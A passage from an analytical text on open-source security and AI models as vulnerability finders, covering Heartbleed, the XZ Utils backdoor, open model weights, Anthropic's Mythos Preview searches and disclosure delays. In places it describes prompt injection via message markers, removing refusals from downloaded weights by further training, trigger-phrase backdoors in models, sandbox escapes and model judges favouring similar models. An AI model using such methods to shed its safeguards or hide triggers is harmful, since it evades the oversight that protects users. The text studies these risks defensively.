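This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that extra developers caused the vulnerabilities. Vulnerable Linux files had also been changed an average of 14 times, compared with four for the others, and frequently changed files contain more new code. Important files may also attract both more programmers and more people looking for flaws, so a larger share of their vulnerabilities is found. Meneely counted only people who had changed a file, but Raymond's law also covers people who just test or read the code, and version histories don't record them. A fairer test would compare files of similar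 size, age and importance that different numbers of people had examined, but nobody records how many people have examined each file.

### Heartbleed and the price of attention

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. In 2012 its developers released a version with a fault, later named Heartbleed, in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. OpenCV's image code similarly used a number supplied by the attacker without checking it.

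Anyone could have read the faulty code behind Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, for two years before Google's Neel Mehta and a group at the Finnish company Codenomicon both found it. The bug became public in April 2014.

Few people had been paid to look for faults in OpenSSL. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the next Heartbleed bug lurking*, the project had 11 developers, only one of them full-time, and had received $2,000 in donations the year before. Kamp, in *Quality Software Costs Money*, calculates that this buys about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. OpenSSL's foundation also had income from support contracts and consulting, which this calculation leaves out, but it had never taken in more than $1 million a year, according to a statement from its fundraiser reproduced in *Economics of free software*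 (2014). Consulting customers also pay for work on their own problems, which seldom involves searching for old faults.

Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015)). He was probably right, but the same excuse could be made for any fault that survives, which makes Raymond's law difficult to disprove. If the law applies only when people really are looking, it gives no assurance about code just because it is open to inspection.

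Thousands of companies depended on OpenSSL, and any of them could have paid for an audit. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains why they might all decline. In his model, each party i chooses an amount of effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works depends on the total effort, so each party tries to maximise

P(x₁ + x₂ + …) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

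The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost works until its own benefit no longer justifies another hour. By then, another hour is even less worthwhile for everyone else, so they contribute nothing.

Suppose 100 companies use the same open-source gateway, and each would lose the equivalent of ten weeks of an engineer's work if a serious fault did damage. Suppose also that x weeks of examining the code reduces the chance of that damage to e^(−x). A company acting alone would do about 2.3 weeks of examination, which leaves a 10% chance. If the companies planned together, they would consider their combined loss of 1,000 weeks and do 6.9 weeks, reducing the chance to 0.1%. Adding another 100 identical companies would make a longer examination more worthwhile for the group, but without joint planning the total done would stay at 2.3 weeks.

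A larger crowd helps in this model if its members differ, because it is then more likely to include somebody with very low costs, such as a student who enjoys hunting for bugs. If the student's time costs a tenth as much and the stakes are the same, they will work for 4.6 weeks and reduce the chance of damage to 1%. Bounties and professional reputation, which the model leaves out, can also make the work worthwhile for people who don't use the software.

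Varian also considers systems that are only as reliable as the least careful party makes them. Adding people with different costs of effort makes such a system less reliable. Finding faults depends mostly on total effort, but writing code is often closer to this weakest-link case, since one careless change can create a vulnerability. More people examining the code could therefore make software safer, while more people writing it could make it less safe, which would fit Meneely's figures.

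### Popular AI projects that few people had checked

From late 2024 to early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics examined 25 widely used open-source AI projects for Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work. The projects had between about 2,000 and 172,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Nineteen of the 25 ran no static security analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Such tools are widely available, and some are free. Sixteen projects had no security policy, so an outsider who found a flaw had no instructions for reporting it privately. Twenty relied on other packages with known vulnerabilities, and five of those projects relied on at least 100 vulnerable packages each.

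The auditors then spent four hours reading each project's code, 100 hours in total, and found ten vulnerabilities specific to language models, including several prompt injections. One injection let an ordinary user type the markers that separate messages and pass off text as an instruction from the application. The auditors also set up continuous fuzzing for one project, and the fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

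These results suggest that few people had checked the projects' security, even though many used them. Thirteen of the projects had CVE entries from the previous two years. The auditors looked for signs of earlier security work on the other 12 and found none, so those projects probably had clean records because nobody had checked them. An operator who chose a project for its lack of reported vulnerabilities could easily have picked the least examined one. Some of the projects may have improved since, and the audit did not cover closed AI products, which may be just as bad.

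### When the contributor is the attacker

Open projects accept code from strangers, some of whom are hostile. None of the 25 projects consistently required two maintainers to approve a change before accepting it.

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 this person added a backdoor to a new release. The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely. Part of the code that activated it was in the packaged release but not the public repository, so people who read only the repository would not have seen the whole attack.

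Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He had not been auditing the code, and a less curious engineer might have ignored the delay. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version.

Anderson's theorem doesn't cover this kind of fault, because the two sides weren't searching the same random supply of faults. The attacker knew about the backdoor from the start and had hidden it from everyone else. Openness helped the attacker get in, but it also helped Freund, who could trace a slow login through several programs written by other people. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could have done little more than complain to the vendor. An employee could plant a backdoor in closed software too, but employers normally know who their employees are,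 while nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

### Open model weights

Publishing a model's weights raises some of the same questions as publishing code, but the two differ in what outsiders can repair and what an attacker can do with a copy.

Chris Wright argues in a 2026 Red Hat statement that open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses that would stay hidden in proprietary systems, and that relying on a few closed providers concentrates risk. Attackers will use whatever models they like, so defenders without access to open ones may not understand the tools used against them. Red Hat sells support for open-source software and would benefit if companies built on open models.

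Wright's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. He says proprietary models were involved in the attack and open-weight models were critical to stopping it. This is a good argument for letting defenders run capable models on their own machines. But it doesn't show whether examining a model's weights helps defenders, because they can run a model without learning anything about its weights.

One argument against release is that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If somebody finds a vulnerability in vLLM, its programmers can publish a fix, and most operators will want to install it. If somebody finds that an open model gives usable instructions for making a poison, the developer can release a safer version, but anyone who wants the instructions will keep the old one. Anderson's theorem assumes that people fix faults as soon as they find them,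 and that assumption fails for this kind of misuse.

Safeguards are also much easier to remove from a downloaded model. Anyone with the weights can run the model without separate filters such as Anthropic's classifiers. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but further training on examples of compliance can weaken or remove them. Altering a model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did to measure rare failures, can also make it more likely to give harmful answers.

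How much damage publishing a model does depends on what the model can do and what is already available. A model no more capable than existing open ones gives an attacker very little. The argument against release is much stronger for a model that could give a novice real help with a weapon or find vulnerabilities that cheaper tools miss.

The benefits of examination also differ between code and weights, because each reveals things that the other does not.

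| Question | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gateway check who sent a request? | A reader can find the check, or see that it is missing | They contain no information about the gateway |
| How likely is the model to give a particular harmful answer? | The code that runs the model does not show this | An examiner can calculate the probability, even if it is far too small to observe by sampling |
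| Could a rare input trigger hidden behaviour? | A reader can often find the branch without knowing the input | An examiner may have to guess the input, or find traces of it in the model's internal activity |
| Can an outsider repair a flaw? | Often, by changing a few lines | Sometimes, by further training, which may change other behaviour |

An examiner with the weights can also run millions of tests without the developer's permission, and repeat them years later on exactly the same model. If an outsider tests a closed model through its public interface, the developer may replace the model, limit the number of queries, or close the outsider's account. Having the weights therefore helps research, but researchers can't tell from the weights alone what data the developer used for training or why the model learned a particular habit.

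A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils would be harder to trace in a model. A malicious developer could train the model to behave normally until a certain phrase appeared in its input. An engineer who noticed something odd could study the model's internal activity, but could not trace the cause line by line through source code.

Much of an AI system's security doesn't depend on the weights. Wright himself says that most of the components that need securing are ordinary software, such as the program that runs an agent and the sandbox that confines it. A developer could publish all of that code while keeping the weights private, and outsiders could then look for missing permission checks and unsafe file formats without anyone gaining an unrestricted copy of the model. The developer could also let selected researchers examine the weights on its own machines. Far fewer people could examine them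 this way than after a public release, but the developer could still publish the weights later if these researchers found nothing alarming.

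## AI systems as examiners of software

A language model can cheaply read the dull parts of open-source projects that volunteers leave unread. In AI frameworks, outsiders have mostly contributed labour that the developer could have bought, so a developer with thousands of AI agents might be able to do without outsiders.

### From source code to a confirmed fault

In spring 2026 Anthropic searched open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple system.

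The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting fault. A file of constants gets 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet might get 5. Agents then start on the highest-rated files. Each agent works in a sealed container with the program and its source code, and is told, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. It reads the code and runs the program to test for suspected faults until it gives up or can write a report with an input that triggers a fault. Another agent then judges whether the reported fault is real and important. People check the most severe faults before reporting them to the maintainers.

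Each agent gets a different file because otherwise hundreds of them might report the same bug. Copies of one model have nearly the same strengths, so the system's designers had to add the variety themselves.

Memory errors suit this method well. The tool AddressSanitizer detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't, so an agent can quickly discover that a guess was wrong. A missing permission check produces no such error report. The program runs normally, and the agent has to work out which actions the program should have blocked.

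### Old faults in well-tested code

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old fault in it that let a stranger crash a machine over the internet.

When data arrives with gaps, the receiving computer can tell the sender which stretches it already has, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. It compared positions by subtracting them, which gives the wrong sign when they are about two billion apart. An attacker could report a start that far from the real positions, making it appear to lie both before the gap and after everything received so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list and crashed when it tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one.

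The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

An AI system searched FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, and found a 16-year-old vulnerability. The search cost about $10,000. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, so that the last slice gets the reserved number. This makes FFmpeg write outside its memory. Years of heavy fuzzing had missed the fault, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

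Random testing, the kind of search the k/t law describes, would almost never trigger either fault. An agent that reads the code can work out the one number that triggers each fault and try it straight away. A patient human reader could do the same, but apparently none had.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested AI examiners in a contest whose final took place in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the final, reports that each team's system ran without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 70 faults in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams found 54 of them and repaired 43, in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real faults that nobody had planted. The teams had found only 37% of the planted faults in the semifinal a year earlier, according to The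 Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but this counts each proof, patch and report separately. Dividing the total cost of $359,000 by the 72 different faults gives about $5,000 per fault. Seven different systems together found the 54 planted faults, so the result is better evidence of what a small group of developers can find than of what one developer with many agents can.

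Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing the AI model Mythos Preview. From 2012 to 2022, Mozilla's staff and outsiders together submitted about 550 valid security reports a year on Firefox. The model therefore found roughly half a year's worth in a browser that bounty hunters had searched for many years.

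### How many of the reports are right

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate faults in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Security firms that work with Anthropic had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed nearly all. The software's maintainers have been harder to convince. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares their severity ratings with the model's. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes what the maintainer of cURL thought of the reports he received.

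| Who judged the reports in 2026 | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working for Anthropic, April | 198 reports | 89% agreed exactly with the model's severity rating |
| Mostly outside firms working with Anthropic, May | 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% real; 62.4% high or critical |
| Outside firms working with Anthropic, November | 6,376 findings of any severity | 94.2% real |
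| Maintainers, September | Findings that they and the model had both rated | Maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical, the model 91.5% |
| cURL's maintainer, November | 34 reports | 19 not vulnerabilities; 6 of low severity |

The 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The cURL reports may be worse than average, because Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. Most of the reviewed findings are probably real bugs, but far fewer are serious vulnerabilities.

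Anthropic's agents often found the same faults. Of 7,349 entries in the company's public ledger, 1,654 (23%) repeated another of its own findings. In stable releases of Chrome and Firefox, only about 9% of vulnerabilities had a second finder. The two figures measure different things, and the agents could keep finding the same faults because maintainers had repaired few of them. Even so, one would expect a high share of duplicates from examiners with very similar strengths.

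### Sixty hours on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

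For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as big to provide the intended security, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Specialists already knew where a weakness might be, because earlier work had proved that an efficient way to find a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible. That work had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. The model therefore contributed highly skilled labour more than a new perspective.

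The model also did not reliably persist with hard problems. Two agents investigated the key idea for the HAWK attack, and one wrongly rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. In a parallel project on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, the model at first would not look for better attacks because it judged that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. It had presumably picked up this view from the human literature. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new before it found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES.

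### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Thousands of agents can replace a crowd only if they don't all miss the same faults. Most of the evidence on this comes from multiple-choice questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among each question's three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually more wrong answers to choose from, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

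Random choice is a weak baseline because both people and models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the increase with accuracy, since good models that all gave the right answer would be marked wrong together.

The pattern still appears in recent tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This last figure is the most relevant to software faults, because one examiner who can demonstrate a fault is enough. It somewhat overstates what the models knew, though, since a few of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

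An examiner who misses a fault gives no wrong answer to compare, so for software it is more useful to ask how often two models fail on the same item. A measure called error consistency does this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models succeed or both fail, and c_exp is the share expected if their failures were unrelated. Suppose two models each find 90 of 100 faults. If their failures were unrelated, they would on average both find 81 faults and both miss one, so c_exp is 0.82. If they instead both miss eight, they both find 88, so c_obs is 0.96 and k is 0.78. k is 0 when the models overlap as much as they would by chance, and 1 when they miss exactly the same faults.

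*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. The new version, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so it counts two models as similar if they narrowly prefer different answers, but not if they confidently choose different wrong answers. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

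They also had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers favoured models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and attribute it to markers accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

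### A developer's model and the developer's code

Anthropic reviews its own code with Claude, which it describes as extremely effective at the task. But if related models both write and review a program, a misunderstanding they share could go unnoticed at both stages.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were unrelated.

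The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. The experiment tested agents on writing code, not on reviewing it, but a model that makes this mistake in its own code would probably also accept it in a review, and might write tests that expect the wrong circle.

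When the programs voted in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each.

Snyk, which sells a code-scanning tool, tested AI examiners more directly. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times on each of ten small programs and compared the results with 44 faults that Snyk's tool reports. When a configuration found one of these faults at all, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 cases), so repeating the same configuration added few new ones.

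The models' other reports were much less consistent. About half (80 of 161) appeared in only one of the five runs. Some may describe real faults, so repeating the runs might have found new ones, but it also produced more reports for someone to check.

In all five runs on the largest program, the best configuration missed every listed path-traversal fault, a type of fault that lets users reach files outside the permitted folder. All 25 runs on another program produced a report that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the program only printed the query and had no database. All 25 runs on the largest program produced a similar report that was probably correct, and Snyk's tool had missed that fault.

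The list of faults came from Snyk's own tool, and Snyk would benefit if customers decided they needed that tool as well as a language model. The models are also older than Anthropic's best. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that a November release finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessors. A better model would presumably miss fewer faults, but running it five times wouldn't reveal many of the faults it consistently overlooks.

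Even without a crowd of examiners, a developer can use different methods so that one may catch flaws another misses. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) compares models that receive the same code as plain text, as a tree of its grammatical structure, or as a map of the order in which its steps can run. The models made different mistakes, and the one that read plain text often caught vulnerable functions that the others missed. A developer can also run a rival's model or a conventional scanner.

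Shared mistakes matter less when a test can settle the question. If an input crashes the program, the crash confirms the report even if the agent checking it resembles the one that wrote it. The risk is greater for faults that nobody reports. In Anthropic's system, one model rates the files, searches them and judges the reports, so if it wrongly rates a file as harmless, that file goes to the end of the search queue.

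### Attackers and outsiders with the same tools

Attackers have also begun to use these tools. Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Other attackers could combine automated tools with cheap open models, which developers cannot stop them from using. Anthropic recommends basic precautions such as stricter default settings and multi-factor authentication because they help even if a patch arrives late.

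Models have also become much better at turning a fault into a working attack. An earlier model built a working exploit from a set of Firefox vulnerabilities only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the same vulnerabilities, it built a working exploit 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training have asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

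Anderson's argument about open and closed code can be adapted to estimate roughly what happens when attackers and defenders both get faster tools. Suppose a program follows the k/t law, with k equal to 50, and has had 10,000 hours of testing. An attacker then needs about 200 hours to find a fault. If AI makes the search 100 times faster without changing which faults are easy to find, the attacker needs only two hours. To restore the 200 hours, the defender must test with the same AI for 9,900 hours and repair each fault as soon as it is found. That is nearly as long as all the earlier testing, but a thousand agents could do it in about ten hours.

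In this model, attackers and defenders with equally fast tools eventually return to where they started. Until then, the result depends on who gets the tools first, who can pay for more agents, and how quickly maintainers can make repairs. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to end up better off than they started, partly because they can search new code before releasing it, but accept that attackers might gain more at first.

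Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by initially limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and some open-source developers. The advantage was never complete, because GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, came close to Mythos Preview on most exploit-building tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

Outsiders who want to help also have access to capable tools. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems after the contest. Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old. An independent researcher could run similar searches without anyone's permission, but someone would have to pay for them. The $20,000 search of OpenBSD cost up to ten times what OpenSSL received in donations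 in the year before Heartbleed.

Outsiders have less control over the strongest models. In August 2026 Anthropic made Mythos 5 available for scanning customers' code, but gave customers only the findings, not direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). An outsider with an unusual idea about where to look, like the students who built GRIEF, might be unable to try it with that model.

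### What the agents are asked to find

An agent in a sealed container sees a program and its source code, but not how people use the program. It could try many more settings and schedules of requests than a human tester, but it would have to guess which ones resemble LinkedIn's. An agent told to find vulnerabilities is also unlikely to notice an unmet need, such as the European fetchmail users' wish to limit their phone bills.

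Operators can supply some of this missing knowledge by running agents on their own settings and traffic logs. Businesses have begun to scan their own code, and Opus 4.7 helped repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers. Cheap agents could therefore make outsiders more useful, because people who know how a system is used would no longer need to be expert bug hunters.

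The developer also decides which findings matter. Anthropic's dashboard counts some bugs as real even though the maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for instance because the bugs fall outside the project's threat model. If a developer gives its own agents the same threat model, the agents may discard such bugs before anyone else sees them. Operators whose networks differ from what the developer assumed would then have to find those bugs themselves.

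## From a reported flaw to a repaired system

On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in LMCache when operators had no fixed version to install. LMCache is open-source software that stores an inference engine's intermediate results and shares them between machines. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that an attacker who had not logged in could run code on the cache server by sending it one network message.

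The server made an old mistake: it unpacked a pickle contained in one type of message before checking what type of message had arrived. LMCache first released the faulty code in October 2025. A month later, Oligo Security published an account of nearly the same mistake in half a dozen other projects, but no one publicly reported the flaw in LMCache for another eleven months.

By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators who want several machines to share a cache must give the server an address the others can reach, and LMCache's own example of this setup opened the server to every network the machine was on. JFrog advised operators to keep the server on a trusted network until a fix was available.

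OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability record dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as the fix. The maintainers replaced pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data, and changed the example setup so that other machines can't connect to it. By then, exposed operators had gone up to nine days with the flaw publicly described and no fix to install.

Different people control each stage between an examiner's first look and an operator's update, and any of them can stop a report.

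| Stage | Who can stop the report | What happened with LMCache |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A developer who keeps the system closed | The code was public |
| Legal permission | The developer, through its terms of use, or a court | The licence lets anyone test their own copy |
| Discovery | Nobody in particular, if no one looks in the right place | About a year passed |
| Submission | A finder who sells the flaw or gives up, or a developer with no private channel | JFrog published its flaw; a GitHub user posted six other reports in public |
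| Triage | Whoever reads the reports and ranks them | The project had published no advisory by 7 October |
| Repair | The maintainers, or another project whose code they use | No fixed version existed on 7 October |
| Release | Whoever approves new versions | Version 0.5.6 was out by 16 October |
| Installation | Each operator | Each operator had to upgrade separately |

The six other reports appeared the day before JFrog's, and the maintainers had not confirmed them. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four LMCache flaws that entered the public catalogue on 7 October, and these may overlap with the six. One of the four let anyone who could reach a management service send it a script to run.

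LMCache had four releases in six weeks that summer, but 282 proposed code changes were still waiting for a decision in early August, according to Snyk's *lmcache*. One of them may have been the repair for an earlier flaw. LMCache had shortened each image's identifier to one of 65,536 values, so two images could share a value and the engine could use the wrong cached results. The flaw was in the catalogue by 4 June, when a proposed repair was awaiting acceptance, according to GitLab. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-10813* lists version 0.5.5 as the first with a repair, and that version came out after 5 August.

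The delay is understandable because the flaw had a very low severity score. An attacker would need local access and considerable skill to exploit it. But the score only measures what an attacker could do, and images can also share a value by accident. With about 300 images in the cache, there is about a 50% chance that at least two share a value.

### Permission to look

Anyone could test LMCache on their own machine, but an outsider usually needs an account to test a closed model. The developer can close that account or sue for breach of its terms. American prosecutors can also charge people for unauthorised access to computers, although since 2022 the Justice Department has told them not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies, and it isn't clear that testing a chatbot for biased or dangerous advice counts as security research.

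*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes how OpenAI responded when researchers found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual style and reproduce text from its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw, waited 90 days and published their findings. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it. An honest researcher who wanted to check the repair would now have to violate those terms, which a thief would ignore.

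In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. This promise matters most to researchers the developer did not invite, since invited evaluators already have permission. But the developer can decide not to invite those evaluators again. A government institute such as AISI is harder to exclude, though it can also depend on the developer's cooperation, as it did when a configuration problem kept it from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Researchers protected only by a safe harbour don't need an invitation, but they have only the access that customers have.

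### Too many reports

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, described how much time bad reports take in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025). By July 2025, about a fifth of that year's security reports looked like careless AI output, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. cURL received roughly two reports a week, and each took three or four people between half an hour and three hours. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours on reports for each real vulnerability.

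Stenberg later ended cURL's bounty to remove the incentive to send poor reports. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, so ending it could also discourage some people who find real flaws.

Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, wrote on the news site LWN that reports to the Linux kernel's security team had risen from two or three a week to about ten a week, and by 2026 to five to ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Filtering out nonsense reports won't help much, because every correct report needs a repair.

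Tarreau also saw daily cases of different people reporting the same bug, which had not happened before. In Rescorla's argument about whether to report flaws at all, these duplicates imply a higher p, the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw. Developers therefore have less justification for long private delays than they did when duplicates were rare.

Ranking the correct reports is also difficult, because a flaw's severity can depend on other software. LiteLLM's connection tests ran commands on the server, and an attacker at first seemed to need a valid account to exploit them. According to Help Net Security, researchers at Horizon3.ai then confirmed that a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, could remove that requirement. A maintainer could reasonably have put the LiteLLM report lower in the queue because of the account requirement, and so delayed the repair of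 a flaw that was more serious than it first seemed.

### What a developer gains by waiting

Developers sometimes have good reasons to delay a repair. A hurried patch can break customers' systems or miss part of the flaw, as LiteLLM's repair of its missing permission check did. But if attackers break in during the delay, much of the harm falls on operators and their users rather than on the developers.

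Suppose a repair costs the developer $20,000, and without it there is a 5% chance that attackers will do $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, five times the cost of the repair. If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, for instance through lost customers, its own expected loss is $10,000, so it saves money by doing nothing. Suppose the finder then promises to publish the flaw in 90 days, which would raise the chance of an attack to 30%. The developer's expected loss rises to $60,000, so the repair becomes worthwhile.

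In practice, vendors seem to respond when a flaw is made public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The data are much older than today's AI frameworks, whose maintainers may lack time more than motivation.

Deadlines sometimes pass without a repair. On 27 January 2026 the security firm Striga reported two flaws in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Together they let an attacker plant lasting malicious code through the Windows version's update system. Striga could not warn Ollama's users without also informing attackers. It published the flaws after 90 days, when they were still unrepaired, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote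 Process Memory Leak* (2026).

Finders can ask an intermediary such as CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to contact developers for them. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not it has been repaired. On 12 March 2026 it published a note on three flaws in the inference engine SGLang, all of which involved pickle. Orca Security listed no fix for any of them in its own report. By 7 April, 26 days later, CERT/CC had revised its note to name a repaired version.

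LMCache was therefore not unusual in having a public flaw and no repair. *CVE-2026-46432* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records another case from June. LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, always trusted code that came with a model, and had no patch when the flaw became public.

### When the developer calls it intended

A developer can also reject a report by saying that the software is supposed to work that way. Ray, a framework from Anyscale, spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who could reach its job-submission service could run code on those machines, because Ray did not check who was submitting a job. TechTarget reports that Anyscale did not consider this a vulnerability or even a bug.

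Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run the code people send it, and that its documentation tells operators to keep it inside a strictly controlled network. Oligo replied that attackers were already exploiting exposed installations. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* also reports Oligo's complaint that some security scans missed the flaw because Anyscale disputed the CVE entry, leaving many operators unaware of it. NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the flaw as disputed, although operators can turn on authentication in version 2.52.0 and later.

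Anyscale's position is defensible for operators who followed its instructions, but another flaw showed that even they were less safe than Anyscale implied. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes how a malicious website could send commands to Ray through the browser of a programmer who was running it. Ray was supposed to block browser requests by checking whether their identifying text began with "Mozilla", but attackers could get around this check in Firefox and Safari. A controlled network gives little protection if a browser inside it relays an attacker's commands. Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw.

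The dispute over the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to outside tools, is more evenly balanced. An application can connect to a tool by starting it as a program on the same machine, so the official code runs whatever command the application supplies. The security company OX Security found applications that let strangers choose the command. LiteLLM's connection tests started tools this way.

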